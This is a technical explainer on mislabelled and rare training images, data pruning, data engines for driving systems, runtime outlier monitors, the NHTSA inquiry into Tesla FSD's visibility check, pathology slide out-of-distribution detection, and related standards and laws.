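| Planted picture | A rhinoceros labelled "warthog" by a poacher | Remove it and check others from the same source |
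| Rare but valid picture | A curlew chick | Keep it and collect more |
| Class the model lacks | A pangolin | Collect more and add a class, or keep it for testing |

Wrong labels and rare but valid pictures are especially hard to tell apart, yet they need opposite treatment.

### What a rare image contributes

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a model's answer for a training image depends on having trained on that image. They call this memorisation:

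mem(i) = P(correct on image i after training with i) − P(correct on image i after training without i)

The probabilities are calculated over many training runs. If models label a picture of a curlew chick correctly in 90% of the runs that include it and 20% of the runs that leave it out, its score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. An ordinary picture of a fox might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because models can learn to recognize it from the other fox pictures.

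Leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 ImageNet models, each on a random 70% of the images. They scored each image by how much more often it was classified correctly by models trained on it than by models trained without it. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more, and the highest-scoring ones were a mix of atypical pictures, ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. Removing that 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images, so the images that looked most like errors contributed more to accuracy, as a group, than average.

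Much of this value came from individual images that helped with similar test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. In ImageNet they found 1,641 pairs involving 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, deleting the training images in such pairs reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. The strongest effects, above 0.4, almost always came from near duplicates or photographs taken together. More than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of these came from similar pictures in different sets of photographs.

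A high memorisation score does not justify keeping an image, because mislabelled images get high scores too. If a rare kind of animal appears only once, there may be no way to distinguish it from an error using the rest of the data, so someone has to look at the image.

The scores also take a lot of computation. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the final layer on CIFAR-100 as a shortcut, they found 38 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

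### Images that every model gets wrong

Developers often collect the images that current models get wrong, either to train on them again or to build a harder test. This practice, called hard-example mining, also collects mislabelled images, because a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect with the new ImageNet labels from the ReImageNet project. All 66 classifiers in one part of the study got the same 1,892 validation images wrong. Of the 1,833 that ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could have named one of the others. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single kind of object, and these are the images that hard-example mining is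 meant to find.

As more classifiers are added, the share of wrong labels among the remaining images rises because correctly labelled images drop out faster. Guo's figures imply that all 66 classifiers failed on about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. With only one classifier, a ResNet-50, a quarter of the images remained, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4.

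Giving extra weight to such images would mostly train the model on errors. Ranking images by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label found nearly the same share of wrong labels, 58%, so a strict failure filter works much like a label-error detector. Guo therefore recommends relabelling the flagged images before treating the rest as hard. Two separate relabelling projects agreed that only 444 of the 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers got wrong showed nothing but the labelled class. Another 36 models were correct 44% of the time on these 444 images and 22% of the time on the full 5,735, so the verified images were still difficult.

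Published benchmarks show the value of checking flagged images. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model could not classify in any of 324 crops, and for 32% of those taken from ImageNet, none of the accepted labels is correct. ImageNet-A also began with images that classifiers got wrong, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. One annotator found wrong labels in 10% of 140 ImageNet-A pictures, about the same share as in ImageNet. Human selection may not be the only reason for this lower rate, because ImageNet-A's filter let the classifier choose among only 200 classes, and Guo found that this restriction also reduces the build-up of errors.

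### Removing images

Data pruning removes part of a training set to save computation or improve quality. Many methods rank images by difficulty. One common score, EL2N, is the distance between a classifier's probabilities and the recorded label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If an image labelled "cat" gets probabilities of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for fox, its score is √(0.8² + 0.7² + 0.1²), or about 1.07. If the cat probability were 0.95, the score would be below 0.1.

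Some methods keep the images with the highest difficulty scores, assuming that easy ones add little. This can fail badly when a developer removes a large share of the data. In one comparison in *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained on the half of the images with the highest EL2N scores reached 38% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on a random half. Mislabelled and very unusual images also get high scores, so a small set of the hardest images may contain many that teach the model little.

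Removing the hardest images instead can help if the developer stops early enough. The evidence comes from a study of crop maps published in July 2026, Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues' *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*. Each training example was a location, usually the centre of a field, with a crop label and features computed from a year of satellite and weather data. Shah and colleagues looked for suspicious labels in three steps:

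1. Group the examples by crop and area, so that wheat in one region is compared only with other wheat nearby.
2. Score each example by its distance from the centre of its group and from its nearest neighbours there.
3. Flag scores far above the group's median, but never more than 10% of a group. Grade the flagged examples by how extreme they are, with roughly the top 1% of the group in the highest grade.

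They then trained models with eleven treatments, ranging from removing only the highest grade to removing everything flagged. Some treatments gave suspicious examples less weight. With the stricter of two detector settings, the best treatment raised macro-F1 in all five regions tested, by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each crop, so rare crops count as much as common ones. Removing every flagged example was the worst treatment on average. In a quicker test with a simpler classifier, removing every flagged example lowered macro-F1 by 1.1 points, while removing only the examples the detector rated least reliable raised it by 0.7.

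Nearly all of the improvement was on rare crops. F1 rose by 15 points for millet in Southern Asia but hardly changed for common crops. Wrong labels probably do more harm in a small class, which has fewer correct examples to outweigh them.

The individual gains are uncertain because Shah and colleagues trained each regional model only once per treatment, and repeated runs without any cleaning varied by about 0.8 points. Reporting the best of eleven treatments also makes the gains look larger. The best treatment differed between regions, and stronger filtering worked better where the labels were noisier. A developer would therefore have to compare several treatments on separate test data.

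### Effects on under-represented groups

A filter can remove a whole group of valid images because the group is small. In Waterbirds, a benchmark for this problem, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A classifier can label most of the images correctly from the background alone, but it will then have difficulty with a duck on land. A filter that keeps easy images will tend to remove images like that one.

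Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested several ways of choosing a subset of images on ten data sets of this kind. The table gives accuracy on the group the model handles worst (worst-group accuracy) after training on 40% of the images. The hardest images are those with the highest EL2N scores, and the easiest are those with the lowest.

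| Data set | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| UrbanCars, misleading backgrounds | 44.8% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CelebA, faces labelled by hair | 58.9% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Keeping easy images gave the worst results on three of these data sets but the best on CelebA. Keeping the hardest images stopped working when the subset fell below about 10% of the data for Waterbirds and 40% for MetaShift. Leaving out the images with the top 3% of scores, many of which are probably mislabeled, helped in some of these cases. Dharmasiri and colleagues warn that average accuracy can remain high while the filter systematically excludes a minority group.

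Pruning can improve results for small groups if most of the removed images come from large ones. *RCAP* (2026) keeps most or all of the images in minority classes. On ImageNet, Waterbirds and CelebA, models trained on its pruned data had higher worst-group accuracy than a model trained on all the data, even with 90% of the images removed. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that removing the hardest images from an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, without regard to class, consistently removed too many from the rare classes. Limiting how much a filter may remove from each class is therefore a sensible precaution, but it cannot protect a group that nobody has recorded, such as waterbirds photographed on land in a collection without background labels.

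Web collections are harder to protect because they have no class labels. Their builders often keep only the pairs whose image and caption CLIP scores as most similar. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) kept the usual top 30% of 12.8 million pairs from the DataComp project. In a sample of about 11,000 images with one face each, face-analysis software counted 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people also passed the filter less often than pairs whose captions used other identity terms.

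The differences did not always favour the largest group. When Hong and colleagues grouped faces by race, the filter kept pictures in the Black group most often and those in the Asian group least often, with the White group in between. Software assigned all these groups, and its mistakes may differ between them. Some of the differences may also reflect how carefully particular websites caption their images. The study measured what the filter kept, so it does not show how much worse a model trained on those images would perform for any group.

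Filtering repeatedly with a model trained on its own selections can add to the problem. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that such a model tends to choose examples that agree with what it has already learned. The paper uses data mixing to counter this and suggests different filter strengths for different groups. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found a similar bias in synthetic training images, where CLIP filtering favoured standard-looking pictures over more varied ones.

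### One cycle of a data engine

When a deployed system encounters a rare but valid scene, keeping that one image is usually not enough. A data engine is a repeated process of finding more such scenes, labelling them and retraining the model. Driving companies and researchers have documented its steps in the most detail, though usually not all in one publication. The example here is a car that brakes hard because it recognised a tractor with a wide trailer too late.

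*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends running the driving software in the background, without control of the car, and recording around emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters. An outlier score could also trigger a recording. In *CoReVLA* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), when a person takes over from the driving model in a simulator, the system stores the preceding images, what the model did and what the person did instead.

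The car then uploads a short clip. A test vehicle with cameras and laser scanners can produce terabytes of data an hour, so sending everything would be impractical.

Next, engineers search their stored recordings for similar scenes. Chen and Greer (2026), in *SMc2f*, describe a search that starts from a sentence, such as "a tractor with a wide trailer turns in front of the car":

1. CLIP compares the sentence with frames from short, overlapping sections of video and keeps the closest sections.
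2. A language model writes a small program that looks for the described event in the recorded positions and movements of objects. It receives similar searches that worked before as examples.
3. Another model compares the sentence with each movement path found and ranks the results.

Chen and Greer built this search for a benchmark with 10,000 written descriptions and 1,000 driving recordings of 15 seconds each. They report that it found scenes more accurately and with less computation than RefAV, an earlier system that searched only object positions and movements. The later steps can't recover a scene that CLIP discards, so the search may still miss an unusual vehicle that CLIP fails to recognise.

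Engineers can also search for rarity without describing a particular scene. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, used a language model to list the elements in written descriptions of about 200,000 driving images. If nₑ of N images contain element e, its rarity is

r(e) = log((N + α) / (nₑ + α))

where α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An element in 20 of 200,000 images scores about 9.2, while one in half of them scores 0.7. An image's score adds up its elements' rarities, with a correction so that long lists of ordinary objects do not count as rare.

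### Choosing what people should label

Labelling everything the search returns would be expensive. Active learning selects the unlabelled examples that should improve the model most if people label them. These are often the examples the model is least certain about, but more training data does not always resolve uncertainty. A model may be uncertain about a tractor because it was trained on few of them, or about a distant car because the sensors recorded too little of it. More labelled examples would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

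Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, tested this distinction at the self-driving company Waymo. One of their scores is the density score −log p, computed from the features of each detected object. The other starts from five detectors and measures how much their confidence scores v₁ to v₅ vary:

variance = (1/5) Σⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)²

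where v̄ is the average of the five scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.14. The researchers set this score to zero for objects at least 50 metres away or with no more than 200 laser measurements, which removes many of the cases that are hard only because the sensors recorded too little.

People label the highest-scoring objects throughout the clip, and an automatic system labels the rest. Human labels were needed most for rare objects. On large vehicles, a detector trained mostly on automatic labels had an average precision of 43.6%, compared with 60.2% for one trained entirely on human labels, although the two did about equally well on common objects. After people labelled 3% of the remaining data, chosen for rarity, performance on rare objects improved by 31%. Of the driving systems described here, this one gives the clearest evidence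 that choosing rare examples helps.

### Retraining and retesting

Training only on the new clips could make the model worse on other data. *DriveFoundry* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a loop that avoids this by mixing corrected examples with a sample of the older data. A vision-language model helps annotate verified failures, experts correct its annotations, and the corrected labels replace the old ones. After retraining, another evaluation selects the failures for the next round.

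Fine-tuning can also erase useful knowledge from a foundation model. Mao and colleagues found that RecogDrive, a driving model built on a general vision-language model, overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised. Models fine-tuned on several data sets kept more of their earlier knowledge than models fine-tuned on the same amount of data from one source. A retest should therefore include rare objects from outside the latest batch as well as ordinary driving.

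Published gains for complete loops are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues report that CoReVLA completed 50% of the routes in a simulator benchmark, 15 percentage points more than earlier methods, but the systems differed in more than their use of takeovers. DriveFoundry's published results also cover the whole system.

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the added data more directly. A driving model fine-tuned on 10,000 random driving examples had a collision rate of 11.1% in simulated rare events. Adding recordings of rare events reduced the rate to zero, even when synthetic camera views replaced some of the real ones. When the training data also included rare events from a second collection, the rate was 5.6%. These percentages suggest only about 18 test runs, so 11.1% was probably two collisions and 5.6% was probably one.

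### Keeping test images out of training

A data engine can easily produce misleading test results because its searches are designed to find similar scenes. Consecutive frames of the tractor clip are near duplicates, so all the frames from one event should go on the same side of the training/test split. Random splitting does not ensure this. For example, Feldman and Zhang found pictures in CIFAR-100's training set that match pictures in its test set.

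Shah and colleagues split their crop data by map area and source so that neighbouring fields could not end up on both sides of the split. Mao and colleagues had people review about 2,500 of their rarest driving images and set aside 1,000 for testing before building the training set. The same separation applies to search tools. Chen and Greer took the worked examples for their language model only from the benchmark's training recordings.

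Cleaning the test set can also make a model appear better than it is. When Shah and colleagues gave flagged test examples less weight, macro-F1 for crop types rose for 54 of 55 models, by an average of 0.6 points, although the models had not changed. Some of those examples had wrong labels, but others may have been correctly labeled but difficult. To measure the effect of cleaning the training set, a developer has to score the models trained before and after cleaning on the same test images with the same labels. A version history, as recommended in the survey of driving training, records where data came from, which filters were applied and why images were added or removed. It also makes it possible to check for overlap later.

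## Outlier checks in working vision systems

A deployed system often has to act on an unusual image before anyone can look at it. A runtime monitor checks the model's inputs and outputs during use and starts a fallback, such as a warning or a safe stop, when one looks unsafe. The outlier score is only one part of the monitor. Even if the score identifies outliers very well, the monitor can fail because the warning comes too late or, in a car, because the driver has learned to ignore it.

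### From a score to a fallback

Most monitors combine four parts:

1. Input checks look for faults such as a frozen picture, a missing frame, extreme brightness or a blocked lens. They are fast and usually need no learned model.
2. Model-based scores, such as energy or Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual the image is to a network.
3. A decision rule combines the results from several frames, so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.
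4. A fallback takes over when the rule raises an alarm.

A monitor can also score what the system does over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that needs no examples of failure. One part compares the robot's successive plans where they overlap in time, since sudden disagreement between them suggests erratic behaviour. Another uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing, because a robot can behave consistently and still be stuck.

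The decision rule has a large effect on the number of alarms. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of normal frames. If every flagged frame raises an alarm, there are 360 false alarms an hour. If an alarm instead requires at least three flagged frames out of the last five, the chance of an alarm on five normal frames falls to about one in 100,000, which gives less than one false alarm an hour. If the detector flags 80% of frames with a real outlier, five such frames still raise an alarm 94% of the time.

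These figures apply only if errors in successive frames are independent, which they rarely are. A low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in each of the next fifty. Combining frames therefore removes brief errors, such as those caused by a passing reflection, much better than persistent ones.

The right fallback depends on who or what can take over.

| Fallback | Typical use | What it depends on | Cost of a false alarm |
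|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Driver assistance | An attentive driver with time to react | Drivers take later warnings less seriously |
| Handover | Partly automated driving | A person who is ready to take control | An unnecessary and possibly risky change of control |
| Safe stop | Driverless vehicles, factory robots | A safe place to stop and a way to reach it | Blocked traffic or lost production |
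| Human reader | Medical images, camera traps | A qualified person with time to look | Extra reading |

### Delay and alarm fatigue

A correct alarm is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in fog when a stopped lorry becomes visible 120 metres ahead. The monitor takes half a second to raise an alarm, and the driver takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking. By then the car is 30 metres from the lorry, but it needs about 64 metres to stop, even with firm braking.

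The monitor therefore has to respond to the fog before any obstacle appears. It could slow the car as well as warn the driver. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres in the same three seconds and about 29 more while braking, so it stops in time.

Early warnings can cause alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many apparently needless alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. Most foggy drives end without incident. If a driver gets a warning on 50 drives and the cameras would have missed an obstacle on only one, the other 49 warnings look like false alarms. The false-alarm guarantees described earlier can limit how often a detector flags normal images, but they do not measure whether people still respond.

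The opposite problem arises when a system works well almost all the time. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes automation complacency, in which drivers pay less attention because the car handles routine driving smoothly. They may then not be ready to take over when a warning comes.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Most tests in earlier sections measure how well a detector separates OOD images from normal ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guerin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue that a runtime monitor should instead be judged by how many incorrect predictions it discards, because its purpose is to discard unsafe predictions. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

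A monitor can be tested on whether it rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) images or on whether it rejects images the classifier mislabels. Under both tests, it should reject an object from an unknown class, because any label the classifier gives it will be wrong. The tests differ when the classifier mislabels an ordinary image, which the monitor should accept under the OOD test but reject under the other. They also differ when the classifier correctly labels a zebra in fog. If the OOD test counts fog as OOD, the monitor should reject the image under that test even though the label is correct.

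Suppose a classifier misclassifies 90 of 900 normal images, then 60 of 100 images taken in fog. Monitor A detects fog perfectly, while Monitor B responds to signs that the classifier is making errors.

| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy images flagged | 100 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Normal images flagged | 0 of 900 | 112 of 900 |
| Wrong predictions discarded | 60 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
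| Correct predictions discarded | 40 of 850 | 42 of 850 |

Monitor A gets a perfect score as an OOD detector but misses 90 wrong predictions. Monitor B scores poorly on the same test, yet it discards twice as many wrong predictions as Monitor A while discarding almost the same number of correct ones.

Guerin and colleagues ran extensive experiments on popular data sets to test whether such reversals matter in practice. They report that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD detection does not identify the one that detects errors best. They also found that removing erroneous samples from the training data helps train better monitors.

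The ImageNet-OOD study described earlier also supports this, since it found that newer detectors' gains came mainly from accepting normal images that the classifier had mislabelled.

Developers still have good reasons to measure OOD detection in addition to counting the classifier's errors. Counting errors requires test images with correct labels, and developers have few or none for conditions they have not yet met. The count also applies to only one version of the classifier, since retraining changes which images it gets wrong. A correct answer on an unfamiliar image may also be luck. If a classifier trained only on daylight images labels 20 night-time images correctly, that is weak evidence that it will work at night, and the developer would learn from an OOD alarm that the earlier tests do not cover the new conditions.

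A developer could choose between monitors by comparing the share of errors each discards at an acceptable loss of correct answers, and could report out-of-distribution (OOD) detection separately for each kind of distribution shift. Neither measure accounts for the consequences of errors. Confusing a van with a lorry and overlooking a pedestrian each count as one error, so a safety test also has to weight errors by the harm they could cause.

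### The Tesla visibility inquiry

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and needs constant supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a check meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether this check works.

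The fatal crash in the inquiry happened on 28 November 2023. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com, reports that a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla filed its crash report with NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and the next day began developing an update to the check. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars.

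On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and extended it to an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last investigative step. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the check failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In additional crashes NHTSA found through Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

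For those crashes, an OOD test would record whether the monitor flagged the degraded image, while an error-based test would record whether it raised an alarm when FSD failed to detect the vehicle ahead, whatever the visibility.

Tesla told NHTSA that the updated check might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, which implies that it would probably have made no difference in the other six. In a second summary with the same title, which closed the preliminary stage, NHTSA also notes Tesla's public statements that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Better sensor readout might well help with glare, but it could not make objects behind dense fog or dust visible to a camera. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the updated check or which cars had it.

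On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, set out in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several cover the parts of a runtime monitor one by one:

- For timing, NHTSA wants to know how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view once it appears, how soon an alert follows, and how long after the alert the system disengages.
- For detection, it wants the alarm thresholds, the number of training and test images with fog, glare or dust, and counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms.
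- For tuning, it wants details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections.
- For warnings, it wants the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The change to the alert shows the trade-off between alarm fatigue and missed warnings. A silent yellow message is less annoying than a red one with a chime, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is less likely to notice it. NHTSA has asked for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond.

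NHTSA also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. In another request, it listed public posts by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether they match what the system can do. A driver who believes such a post has less reason to expect a warning or prepare for one.

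Nine crashes are not enough to estimate how often the check fails, because nobody outside Tesla knows how often it warned drivers in time. The counts and monthly mileage that NHTSA requested would help with that estimate. Nine may also be an undercount, because Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

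Most of the evidence is not public. Tesla's entire reply to questions from July 2025 is confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought confidential treatment for data on eight incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all 55 documents on the inquiry's web page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

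Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on driver alerts, false alarms and "Radar Saves Us". By early December 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or an end to the inquiry, so the defect remains an allegation.

### A check for pathology slides

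In medicine, the fallback is often a specialist who would have examined the image anyway. For example, if a model sorts lung cancers into two common types and a slide shows a rare tumour, a monitor could withhold the model's answer and send the slide to a pathologist.

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, developed a detector for this purpose called ZIO. It uses a foundation model that learned to match tissue images with text, and it needs only one example slide for each known disease:

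1. Average the text features of several sentences that name the disease, including its synonyms. Call the result t.
2. Compute the features v of the example slide.
3. Scale both to unit length, average them and scale the result to unit length again. This gives a reference w for the disease.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between a new slide and each reference. The outlier score is the negative of the highest similarity.

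The text can help when two slides look alike for reasons unrelated to disease, such as the same stain. Suppose v and t have a similarity of 0.28. A slide of the known disease has a similarity of 0.8 to v and 0.4 to t, while a slide of another disease from the same laboratory has similarities of 0.7 and 0.1. The two slides' similarities to the example slide alone differ by only 0.1. Their similarities to the combined reference are 0.75 and 0.50, a difference of 0.25.

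A whole slide can contain billions of pixels, and the tumour may fill only a small part of it. One version of ZIO therefore divides the slide into patches and, for each disease, averages the similarity scores of the ten best-matching patches. This keeps healthy tissue from hiding a tumour. But if a slide contains both a familiar tumour and an unfamiliar one, the ten best patches may all come from the familiar one, and the detector would accept the slide.

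Kahya and colleagues tested ZIO on more than 14,700 slides from five research collections, with outliers that included rare diseases and diseases closely related to the known ones. They report that it consistently outperformed 40 existing detectors, as well as versions of ZIO that used only text or only images. The comparison may somewhat overstate ZIO's advantage, because the researchers ran the other detectors by training a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, on lists of features that the foundation model had already computed. They chose ResNet-18 because most of the detectors were built for such networks, but pathology researchers commonly use a much simpler final layer.

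The results are also averages over 30 random choices of example slides, whereas a hospital using the method would choose once and might get an unusual slide. Kahya and colleagues cite earlier work in which pathology detectors did not generalise well to slides from other institutions, so a hospital would need to test the detector on its own slides.

The study measured detection on stored slides, not the effect on patients or pathologists. Its standard threshold accepts 95% of normal slides. If a laboratory processes 1,000 slides a day and ten show diseases the model does not know, that threshold wrongly flags about 50. Even if the detector catches eight of the ten, only about one flagged slide in seven is a real outlier. So many false alarms may be acceptable if a pathologist reads every slide regardless, but they matter much more if the laboratory introduced the model so that people could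 read fewer slides. A clinical trial would have to measure the extra reading time and the number of wrong diagnoses prevented.

### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot see through fog. Manufacturers that follow the standard identify the conditions that can trigger such hazards, reduce the risk, test known and unknown scenarios, and monitor safety after release. An outlier detector is one way to reduce the risk, but the standard does not require one.

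ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the choice of training data, the safety argument and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full standard exists. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which can be achieved through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, these systems also need measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system can notice anomalies, guard against relying on it too much, and stop it safely.

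Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to a list of sensitive uses from August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the dates in force may have changed. The Act leaves most of these requirements for cars and aircraft to separate legislation.

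In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices that covers their whole period of use. It recommends that manufacturers plan how to detect and respond to changes in input data and performance after release. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, but it indicates what the agency expects in an application.

European aviation guidance comes closest to requiring an outlier check. In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects applicants to define the operating conditions a machine-learning component is designed for and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. The agency began consulting on more formal specifications in November 2025. None of these documents sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for outlier detectors, so manufacturers have to justify their own limits based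 on the harm that a missed outlier or a needless fallback could cause.
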